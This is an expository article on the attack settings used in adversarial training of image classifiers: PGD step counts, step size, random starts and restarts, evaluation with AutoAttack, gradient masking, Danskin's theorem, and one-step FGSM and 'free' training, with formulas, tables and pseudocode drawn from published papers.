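# Steps, step size, random starts and restarts in the attack used for adversarial training

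## Projected gradient descent and the settings of a training attack

Adversarial training trains a neural network so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier trained in the ordinary way may label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy in which every pixel differs by only a few brightness levels out of 255. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example and call an algorithm that produces one an attack. During adversarial training, an attack perturbs each batch of images to raise the network's error, and the network then learns from the perturbed images with their correct labels.

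The usual training attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in a series of short steps. Its main settings are the number of steps, the step size, the starting point, and the number of restarts. These settings determine most of the compute needed for training. Experiments since 2017 have produced mixed results on how much they affect the robustness of the finished network.

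### The min-max problem

Ordinary training lowers a loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside this objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

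θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image from the data distribution D, y for its label and δ for the perturbation. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel value may change by more than the budget ε. The inner maximization searches for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss on one image, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses this formula.

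The formulation is attractive because a small loss at the true inner maximum guarantees that no perturbation within the budget can fool the network, whichever attack produced it. But nobody can compute the true maximum for a deep network at every training step, since the loss is a non-concave function of thousands of pixel values. A training attack only approximates the maximum, and a poor approximation weakens the guarantee.

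The theoretical justification for the weight update has the same weakness. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, implies that if the loss is continuously differentiable, one can find the perturbation that maximizes it, hold that perturbation fixed, and take the gradient with respect to the weights. A small step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues concede that the assumptions fail in practice, because common network components make the loss non-differentiable at some points and PGD finds only approximate maximizers. They instead support the method with experiments in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily as their networks trained.

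### From one gradient step to PGD

If the loss were linear in the pixels, a single gradient would solve the inner maximization. Each pixel would contribute to the loss independently of the others, so the best move would be to push every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

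The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, and the sign function keeps only the direction of that change. FGSM is crude, but it defeats undefended networks. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and FGSM with a budget of 0.3 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. Real losses curve, however, so the direction that raises the loss at the clean image may no longer raise it at a distance of ε.

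Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took several shorter steps and recomputed the gradient after each. PGD, in the form that became standard for training, adds a random starting point. Its update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size, S is the set of allowed perturbations and Π is projection, the return to the nearest allowed point. With a limit on each pixel, projection is plain clipping: if ε is 8 and a step has carried a pixel to 9 levels above its clean value, the pixel goes back to 8. FGSM is the special case of one step, of length ε, from the clean image. (The word "descent" is a convention. The algorithm climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.)

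Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, write out the training loop essentially as follows:

```
for each epoch:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        δ = uniform random value in [−ε, ε] for each pixel    # or δ = 0
        repeat K times:
            g = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
            δ = clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
        θ = θ − learning rate · gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
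```

The K passes through the inner loop change only δ. Training then updates the weights once, so the next batch is processed with a slightly different network.

### Four settings and what they cost

The attack is usually named by its number of steps K, so PGD-7 means seven steps. The step size α is how far one step moves each pixel before clipping. The attack starts from either the clean image, as in Kurakin's version, or a uniformly random point in the allowed set. A restart repeats the K-step attack on the same network from a new random point, and the attacker keeps the result that is worst for the network on each image.

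A random start is easy to confuse with a restart, but drawing random numbers takes almost no computation, while every restart takes as much as the first run. Mądry and colleagues trained without restarts, reasoning that each image gets a new random start in the next epoch anyway.

Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The weight update needs one more pair. *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) accordingly estimates that an iteration of PGD-K training takes K + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary one. If the attack makes R runs per batch, the count becomes RK + 1 pairs, plus a forward pass for each run to compare the final losses. With seven steps, each batch therefore needs 8 forward-backward pairs for one run and 71 for ten runs.

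Timings by Wong and colleagues closely match this count. They measured seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their fastest method was "free" adversarial training, introduced in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), which gets the gradients for the perturbation and the weights from the same backward pass and so needs one pair of forward and backward passes per batch. It took 13.08 seconds. One-step training took 25.36 seconds, or 1.94 times as long, and PGD-7 took 104.94 seconds, or 8.02 times as long. The formula gives 2 and 8. *Adversarial Training for Free!* puts PGD-7 training of a large network, a wide residual network, on CIFAR-10 at about four days on one Titan X graphics card.

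### Reach

The number of steps K and the step size α together determine the reach, Kα, which is the farthest the steps can move one pixel. The reach an attack needs depends on where it starts. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel that starts at its clean value needs a reach of 8 to get to either limit. A random start may put the pixel 8 below its clean value, and it then needs a reach of 16 if the gradient pushes it towards the upper limit.

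Suppose the gradient pushes a pixel upwards at every step. With seven steps of size 2, a pixel that starts at −5 reaches 7 after six steps. The last step would carry it to 9, so clipping leaves it at 8. A pixel that starts at −7 ends at 7, short of the limit. In general, with K steps of size α, a pixel falls short of the limit if it starts below 8 − Kα. Starting points are uniform between −8 and 8, so the share that falls short is 1 − Kα/16, or zero once Kα is 16 or more.

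| Steps × step size (ε = 8) | Start | Reach | Pixels short of the limit | Mean final displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 8 (FGSM) | clean | 8 | 0% | 8.0 |
| 1 × 8 | random | 8 | 50% | 6.0 |
| 1 × 10 | random | 10 | 37.5% | 6.9 |
| 7 × 2 | random | 14 | 12.5% | 7.9 |
| 2 × 8 | random | 16 | 0% | 8.0 |

The table assumes a constant push, which is the case most favourable to the attack. In a real run, the gradient of some pixels changes sign between steps, so those pixels move back and forth. Reach is therefore an upper limit on how far a pixel can move. It does not show where in the allowed set the loss is highest, and a larger reach does not always help. With a single step, too large a step size can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly collapses while accuracy against the training attack jumps.

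Researchers have long used versions of this arithmetic. Kurakin and colleagues started from the clean image, used steps of 1, and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which was enough to reach the edge of the allowed set while keeping the computation manageable. For ε = 8, their rule gives ten steps. *SORA* (2026) uses random starts with either two steps of 4 or ten steps of 2. At a budget of 8, two steps of 4 have a reach of 8, which would leave half the pixels short of the edge if every step pushed each pixel in the same direction. Ten steps of 2 have a reach of 20, which would leave none short.

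The steps of a training attack can also add up to much less than its nominal budget. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) studies classifiers trained under a fairness constraint. Its training attack starts from the clean input and takes ten steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3, so no coordinate can move by more than 0.10, a third of the permitted distance. The final evaluation uses a random start and ten steps of a fifth of the budget each, which add up to twice the budget. The paper discloses the mismatch and limits its robustness claims to the named evaluation attack. The label "PGD-10, ε = 0.3" omits the step size, so a reader who saw only that label would have thought the training attack much stronger than it was.

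### Robust accuracy and the evaluation attack

The standard measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Researchers run this evaluation attack after training, usually with more steps than the training attack had. A robust accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which attack produced it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD-7 at a budget of 8. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

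An image counts as robust when the attack fails, but an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. For small networks, the gap can sometimes be measured with exact verification, which determines for each image whether an adversarial example exists. Wong and colleagues trained a small MNIST classifier with PGD and found 97.66% robust accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1, while exact verification gave 96.7%. At a budget of 0.3, exact verification already required too much computation, and for larger networks the upper bound is usually the only figure available.

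Adding steps to an attack does not always lower measured robust accuracy much, even when adding restarts does. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 model whose robust accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the evaluation attack had 100 steps. When the attack also had 1,000 random restarts, robust accuracy was 52.9%. The size of that drop is rough because the last figure comes from 1,000 test images, which by itself implies a standard error of about 1.6 points. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, more steps and more starts both lowered robust accuracy: it was 93.2% with 40 steps, 91.8% with 100 steps, 90.4% with 40 steps from 20 starts, and 89.3% with 100 steps from 20 starts.

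*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, warns against evaluating only with the attack used in training, since the network may have adapted to that attack. It recommends doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack still improves, and it notes that earlier work found at least ten random starting points effective. Its rule of thumb is equivalent to the reach rule, with the number of steps proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size. But its step counts are much higher than those of any training attack above, at under 100 or under 1,000 steps of size 1 for a budget of 8, depending on the case, because finding the worst point at the edge of the allowed set takes longer than reaching the edge.

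A more serious failure is gradient masking, in which a network has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. Their tailored attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. PGD adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, and its CIFAR-10 network kept 47% robust accuracy. In many of the broken defences, the masking came from a component the designers had added, such as a non-differentiable processing step. The concern with weak training attacks is that training itself can produce masking, when the network learns a loss surface on which the gradient at the clean image points the wrong way.

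Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of gradient obfuscation: one-step attacks outperform multi-step ones, attacks without gradient access outperform those with it, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger perturbation budget does not increase the attack's success, and an unlimited budget does not reduce accuracy to zero. They caution that these signs may not catch every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticize later researchers for treating them as a conclusive test.

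*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, designed so that evaluators don't have to choose such settings. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different loss functions; the third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label; the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed set, and reviews the step size at checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on at shrinking intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving while the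 step size stayed the same. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far.

Across 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten points for 13 of them. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, it gave 44.04%, compared with the reported 47.04%. Auto-PGD's adaptive step size accounts for little of these differences. Averaged over 43 of the models, robust accuracy under the usual cross-entropy loss was 54.84% with the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% with Auto-PGD. Replacing the loss function lowered the Auto-PGD figure to 48.53%. Croce and Hein trace part of the weakness to cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident in the correct label, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and the attack has no direction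 to follow. In their worst case, a network had 89.48% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under the full AutoAttack ensemble.

According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack has since become the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robust models. Many experiments on training attacks still report only PGD figures, with different numbers of steps and restarts. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still found robustness tests inconsistent in their implementations and computing budgets. A difference of two or three points between networks from different papers may therefore come from the evaluation attack alone.

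## The 2017 recipe: seven steps, a random start and no restarts

Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD, using different settings for each dataset. On MNIST, the attack took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it took seven steps of 2 within a budget of 8. In both cases it started at a random point in the allowed set and ran once per batch. Mądry and colleagues stepped along the sign of the gradient because this made the step size easier to choose.

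The MNIST attack needs 41 forward-backward pairs per batch and the CIFAR-10 attack needs 8. Mądry and colleagues do not explain the difference, but network size may be the reason. The MNIST classifier has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 1,024 units, so a pass through it takes little compute. The main CIFAR-10 classifier is a residual network with layers ten times wider than in the standard version. Mądry and colleagues wanted large networks because some of their small ones predicted the same class for every image when trained with PGD.

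The MNIST attack takes more steps than the CIFAR-10 attack but can move less far relative to its budget. Its forty steps of 0.01 add up to 0.4, or 1.33 times the budget, while the CIFAR-10 attack's seven steps of 2 add up to 1.75 times the budget. If the gradient always pushed in the same direction, a third of the MNIST pixels would stop short of the limit, compared with an eighth on CIFAR-10. The smaller steps do let the MNIST attack correct its direction more often, because it recomputes the gradient after moving a thirtieth of the budget rather than a quarter.

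### The loss surface around an image

A single run from a random start is a good training attack only if most runs end near the highest loss that any run could reach. There was little reason to expect this, since a run on a non-concave loss might stop at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran PGD from many random starts around the same images, on normally trained and adversarially trained networks, and compared the results.

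The 2017 paper first plotted the loss after each step for 20 runs per image, each from its own random start. The loss rose fairly consistently and levelled off after a small number of steps. The curves were also close together, especially on CIFAR-10. The paper then ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range, with no outliers. These losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks than on the normally trained ones.

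The runs ended at different perturbations. The distances between the final points were close to the expected distance between two random points of the allowed set, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with a budget of 8, two random points lie about 362 apart in Euclidean distance, and the maximum is 887. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

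Cevher presents the same pattern in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, in which perturbations optimized from different starts stay far apart while their losses cluster around a value much larger than the clean loss.

From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that if PGD ends at about the same loss from any start, other attacks that rely only on gradients will probably not find much higher maxima either. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand those attacks too. They therefore called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, where "first-order" means that the attack uses gradients but no higher derivatives. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist where gradient methods rarely find them. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack, which includes a search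 without gradients, lowered the reported robust accuracy by only three points.

The study has two limits that matter for restarts. It used five examples, too few to show what happens on a few per cent of images. It also found that the loss concentrates, but robust accuracy depends on which side of the decision boundary an image ends up on.

### The argument against restarts in training

Mądry and colleagues argued that there is "no benefit from restarting PGD multiple times per batch", since every epoch brings new starts anyway. They reported no training run with restarts that would test this.

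The two procedures do not optimize the same thing. Write A(θ, u) for the perturbation that the attack reaches on a network with weights θ from the starting point u. With one start per batch, training lowers the average loss over starting points:

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[L(\theta,\, x + A(\theta,u),\, y)\big]$$

With R starts per batch and only the worst result kept, training lowers the expected maximum:

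$$\mathbb{E}_{u_1,\dots,u_R}\Big[\max_{r\le R} L(\theta,\, x + A(\theta,u_r),\, y)\Big]$$

Suppose that 5% of starting points around a training image lead to a misclassification. Twenty starts at fixed weights then have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of including at least one success. A network trained with 20 restarts would therefore learn from a successful perturbation of this image in about 13 of every 20 epochs. A network trained with one start would do so in about one epoch of 20, and in the other 19 it would learn from perturbations it already classifies correctly. The weights also change between epochs, so a starting point that would have succeeded in the third epoch may fail in the fourth, while others may begin to succeed. Twenty starts spread over 20 epochs thus attack 20 different networks, and training uses the perturbation from each start rather than selecting the worst of the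 20.

Still, the argument is stronger than this suggests. If the losses from different starts lie close together, as in the loss-surface study, the average and the maximum are nearly equal, so restarts add little. Cross-entropy is also never negative, so the largest of R losses cannot exceed their sum, and the expected maximum is at most R times the average. Training that brings the average loss on the training images close to zero must therefore also bring down the expected loss from the worst of R starts.

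Large networks come close to fitting the attacked training images. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* reports that wide residual networks reach 100% accuracy on adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 training images but only 45.8% on perturbed test images. Perfect accuracy does not require zero loss, so restarts might still raise the loss somewhat. But late in training they would turn up few misclassified training images, and most of the shortfall in robust accuracy comes from images outside the training set. Restarts would have to help by changing what the network learns earlier in training, which is possible but harder to argue for.

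Training with 20 seven-step runs per batch would also take nearly 18 times as much computation as training with one. A fair experiment would have to give the network trained without restarts the same compute, for example through more steps or a larger network.

### Restarts after training

During evaluation the weights are fixed, so every random start attacks the same network. Mądry and colleagues varied both the number of steps and the number of starts on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they reported only the effect of extra steps, for both the standard-width and the wide residual network.

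| Network | Steps | Starts | Gradients per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| MNIST | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| MNIST | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| MNIST | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 7 | 1 | 7 | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 20 | 1 | 20 | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 7 | 1 | 7 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 20 | 1 | 20 | 45.8% |

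On MNIST, 20 starts lowered accuracy by 2.8 points and the longer run of 100 steps lowered it by 1.4 points. The restarts had an advantage because they used eight times as many gradients, and nobody reports the result of a single 800-step run. But together the two changes lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, close to the 4.2-point sum of their separate effects, so the restarts mostly fooled the model on images where the longer run had failed.

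If the step size stayed at 0.01 in the longer runs, which the paper does not state, the limited distance a run can move each pixel explains little of the gain from using twenty starts. In 40 steps, a pixel can move at most 0.4 within an allowed range 0.6 wide, so the starting point partly determines where the run can end. In 100 steps, it can move up to 1.0, enough to cross the whole range, but twenty starts still lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, nearly as much as at 40 steps.

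Changing the attack's objective made less difference. In a single 40-step run on MNIST, the model's accuracy was 92.7% under a targeted attack, which pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class. Accuracy was 94.0% under an attack with a loss function from Carlini and Wagner, which made it slightly weaker than the ordinary attack.

On CIFAR-10, increasing the attack from 7 to 20 steps lowered the wide network's accuracy by 4.2 points and the standard network's by 3.4. The longer attack could travel farther and had more chances to correct its direction, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Mądry and colleagues add that other settings did not lower accuracy significantly below the 20-step figure, but they don't list the settings they tried.

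More steps and more starts break more images, even though the loss-surface study found that the loss levels off after a few steps and hardly depends on the starting point. This is partly because a small difference in loss can change the predicted label. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. Suppose that, for one image, the network divides its probability almost evenly between two classes, and runs from different starts end with losses between 0.60 and 0.75. The probability of the correct label then lies between 55% and 47%. A histogram of these losses would look narrow, but only the runs that push the probability below 50% would change the label. Extra steps can have the same effect, since a small late rise in the loss is enough for an image near the boundary.

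Also, only a few images need to behave this way. If 5% of starts succeed on an image, going from one start to 20 raises the chance of breaking it from 5% to 64%. About 470 such images among the 10,000 MNIST test images would account for the full drop of 2.8 points. Five test images picked at random would have a 79% chance of including none of the 470. The real success rates surely vary from image to image, but the calculation shows that the histograms and the accuracy table can both be right.

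MNIST may be a special case because of what the network learned. Mądry and colleagues inspected the trained weights and found that the first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter acts as a threshold and outputs zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. While a pixel is below the threshold, it does not affect the output, so its gradient is zero and a sign-based step does not move it. A random start may or may not lift the pixel over the threshold, where its gradient becomes usable, so the outcome of a run would depend on its start. Mądry and colleagues do not test this explanation, and the network has no equally simple trick available for CIFAR-10 photographs.

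The best evidence on CIFAR-10 comes from the pre-trained model in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. The network was trained against a ten-step attack, first on a reduced-size version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then on CIFAR-10 for five epochs. Pre-training raised accuracy against a 20-step attack from 45.8% to 57.4%. Lengthening the evaluation attack to 100 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, while adding 1,000 restarts lowered it by another 4.3.

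Adding more steps from the same start had therefore almost stopped helping, while restarts still found new failures. The restarts took a lot of computation, at 100,000 gradients per image, and with only 1,000 test images the true gain could be as small as one point or as large as seven.

Restarts can matter far more when a defence has distorted the loss surface. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed training networks to give similar logits (the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities) to pairs of images, such as a clean image and its adversarial copy. They reported that this raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. Mosbach and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, retested several versions. Two of them use no adversarial images in training; one pairs clean images and the other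 keeps the logits small. Both made the loss surface harder for gradient attacks to climb without making the network robust. The version that pairs clean and adversarial images did not improve drastically on adversarial training alone.

PGD with default settings had overstated the robustness of these networks. Mosbach and colleagues recommend searching over a grid of attack settings and adding many random restarts, which helped them find adversarial examples that the default attack had missed. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures suggest correcting the result of a single run by a few points for a network trained with ordinary PGD, but we may learn very little from one run if the network has a distorted loss surface.

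### Danskin's theorem and the choice of one maximizer

Restarts also bear on a problem with Danskin's theorem, the theoretical justification for the weight update. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one image with weights θ and perturbation δ, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over all allowed perturbations. If g is smooth enough in θ, the rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a direction h is

$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta)$$

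where Δ*(θ) is the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, the formula reduces to an ordinary derivative, and a small step against the gradient there lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient is not zero.

The paper's appendix also claims the same for any single maximizer, even when there are several. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this claim is false. The proof takes the gradient itself as the direction h, shows that φ rises along it, and concludes that φ falls in the opposite direction. That step is valid for smooth functions, but a maximum over several functions can have a kink, where it can rise in both directions.

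In the lecture *Mathematics of Data*, Cevher (2023), one of the co-authors, gives a counterexample with a single weight. The loss is θδ and the perturbation δ may take any value from −1 to 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a maximizer. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so the update makes θ negative and increases the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

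The problem can also occur when a different update would lower the worst-case loss. No update could do so at θ = 0, because that is already the best possible weight. Suppose instead that a network has two weights, and two perturbations give the losses θ₁ + 2θ₂ and θ₁ − 2θ₂. The worst-case loss is θ₁ + 2|θ₂|, and at θ₂ = 0 the two perturbations give the same loss. Their gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2). An update with learning rate t against the first gradient lowers the first loss by 5t but raises the second by 3t, so the worst-case loss rises by 3t. An update against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), lowers the worst-case loss by t.

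Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near-ties cause the same problem once the learning rate is large enough. If the second loss starts lower by c, the worst-case loss still rises whenever t is greater than c/3. The loss-surface study found many separate maxima with similar losses, so a training step that uses the gradient at only one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Training may also make such ties more common, since it lowers the highest maximum until another is higher.

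Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi) as a remedy. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it, DDi takes a finite set of M adversarial examples, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for each, and looks for the best weighted combination of these gradients. In the two-weight example, the best combination gives each gradient half the weight. Ordinary restarts at fixed weights would not remove the problem, because keeping only the worst of R runs still leaves a single maximizer. If DDi used ten maximizers, each from its own seven-step run, an update would take at least 80 forward-backward pairs, ten times as many as PGD-7.

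In *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, DDi found better directions than PGD on a small synthetic problem. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable, for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization. Batch normalization rescales a layer's values using statistics of the current batch. Most image classifiers use it together with ReLU, an activation function with a kink at zero. PGD training still gave better results on those networks, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher remarks in his lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

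The two-weight example suggests one possible reason. After the first bad update, the second perturbation has the higher loss, so the next attack will probably find it. An update against its gradient moves θ₂ back to zero. After both updates, the worst-case loss is 2t lower than at the start, the same reduction that two updates against the averaged gradient would have achieved. Successive attacks can therefore do over time the averaging that DDi does within one update. This gives some support to Mądry and colleagues' reliance on fresh starts, though for a reason they did not give, and only if the attack does move to the new maximum. It does not explain why PGD should do better than DDi on the usual networks.

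Even when the maximizer is unique, PGD may not find it. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which a suboptimal perturbation gives a gradient of zero, so training cannot proceed.

Mądry and colleagues partly answer this by noting that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region around it, so the theorem applies within that region. The update then lowers the loss for an attacker confined to the region, again provided that the maximizer there is unique. This guarantee is much weaker than the one that made the min-max formulation attractive, because it does not cover perturbations elsewhere in the allowed set.

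## One step from a random start

Training with FGSM takes about a quarter of the computation of training with PGD-7. Researchers had tried it early on and mostly dismissed it because the resulting networks withstood one-step attacks and little else. Wong and colleagues revived it in 2020 by starting the single step at a random point.

### Label leaking and the degenerate minimum

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet and perturbed half the images in each batch with a one-step attack. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network correctly classified 88.7% of images perturbed with a budget of 8, but only 76.6% of clean images.

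They called this effect label leaking. FGSM computes its direction from the true label, and a single signed step is simple enough that the network can learn to recognize it and infer the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared when they used a one-step attack that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which does not need the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% under attack. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied.

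*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack never used the true labels, so a leaked label cannot fully explain it. The paper suggests that, on a network trained with one-step examples, a small step in the direction given by the gradient at the clean image can lower the loss.

One-step training on the least-likely-class attack avoided label leaking, but it did not make the network more robust to an iterative attack. The network had 23.5% accuracy under a basic iterative attack with a budget of 8, compared with 26.4% for a normally trained network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples but saw no benefit. They thought their networks might have been too small.

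Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained the failure by looking at what one-step training minimizes:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)\Big]$$

The weights θ appear both in the loss and inside the attack. Training can therefore lower this quantity either by making the network resist every allowed perturbation or by bending the loss surface near each image so that the gradient leads to a harmless perturbation. The second solution is gradient masking produced by training itself, a "degenerate" minimum that a sufficiently flexible network can reach.

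Their measurements on ImageNet fit this account. On a normally trained Inception v3, the loss under the one-step attack was on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found. On the version trained with one-step examples, it was 7%. The gradients of the adversarially trained network were misleading but had not vanished, since their average size was 0.17, against 0.10 for the normally trained network. Training had also made the attack produce weaker perturbations, rather than simply teaching the network to resist FGSM-like ones. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for those computed on the normally trained one.

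### The earlier randomized step

If the loss surface is bent only close to the image, an attack can move away before it computes the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues therefore put a random step in front of the gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta,x',y)\big)$$

Here α is the length of the random step, set to half the budget ε. (Elsewhere α is the length of the gradient step.) The random step moves every pixel up or down by ε/2 with equal probability, and the gradient step then moves it by another ε/2.

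This attack worked well for evaluation. On ImageNet, a version aimed at the least likely class raised the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so on this network a random first step was more useful than a gradient step from the clean image. But the random-start attack failed when used for training. A network that Tramèr and colleagues trained with it on MNIST had over 90% accuracy against the same attack but only 18.0% against PGD-20.

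Wong and colleagues identified two differences between this attack and their own. They draw the starting value of each pixel uniformly from the whole range between −ε and ε, and their gradient step has a length of ε or slightly more. They tested the combinations on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 and ten random seeds each. (The formula in their appendix omits the sign function from the earlier start, but their description of it as a point on the surface of a cube implies one.)

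| Start | Step size | Robust accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.15 for each pixel | 0.15 | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| ±0.15 for each pixel | 0.30 | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| uniform in [−0.3, 0.3] | 0.15 | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
| uniform in [−0.3, 0.3] | 0.30 | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

A standard deviation of 36 points around a mean of 35 implies that some runs ended with almost no robustness while others did well. The 18.0% that Tramèr's group found in a single run is therefore weak evidence about the method. The uniform start made the largest difference. The longer step did not help with the old start, but with the uniform start it added 13 points to the mean and nearly removed the variation between seeds.

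Both versions with a step of 0.30 move each pixel by an average of 0.225 in the direction of the gradient step (ignoring the limits at black and white), but their robust accuracies differ by 60 points. So at least on MNIST, the average length of the perturbation does not explain why the uniform start works better.

### "Free" training as the source of the idea

The idea of a non-zero start came from "free" adversarial training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* describes the following loop:

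```
δ = 0
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    repeat m times:
        one forward-backward pass at x + δ gives the gradients for θ and δ
        θ = θ − learning rate · gradient for θ
        δ = clip(δ + ε · sign(gradient for δ), −ε, ε)
```

The method updates both δ and the weights after every pass, so each perturbation comes from weights that are one update old. The perturbation needs several steps to become strong, so the method replays each batch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs by m. Each step has the full length ε. δ carries over to the next batch, even though it was computed for other images.

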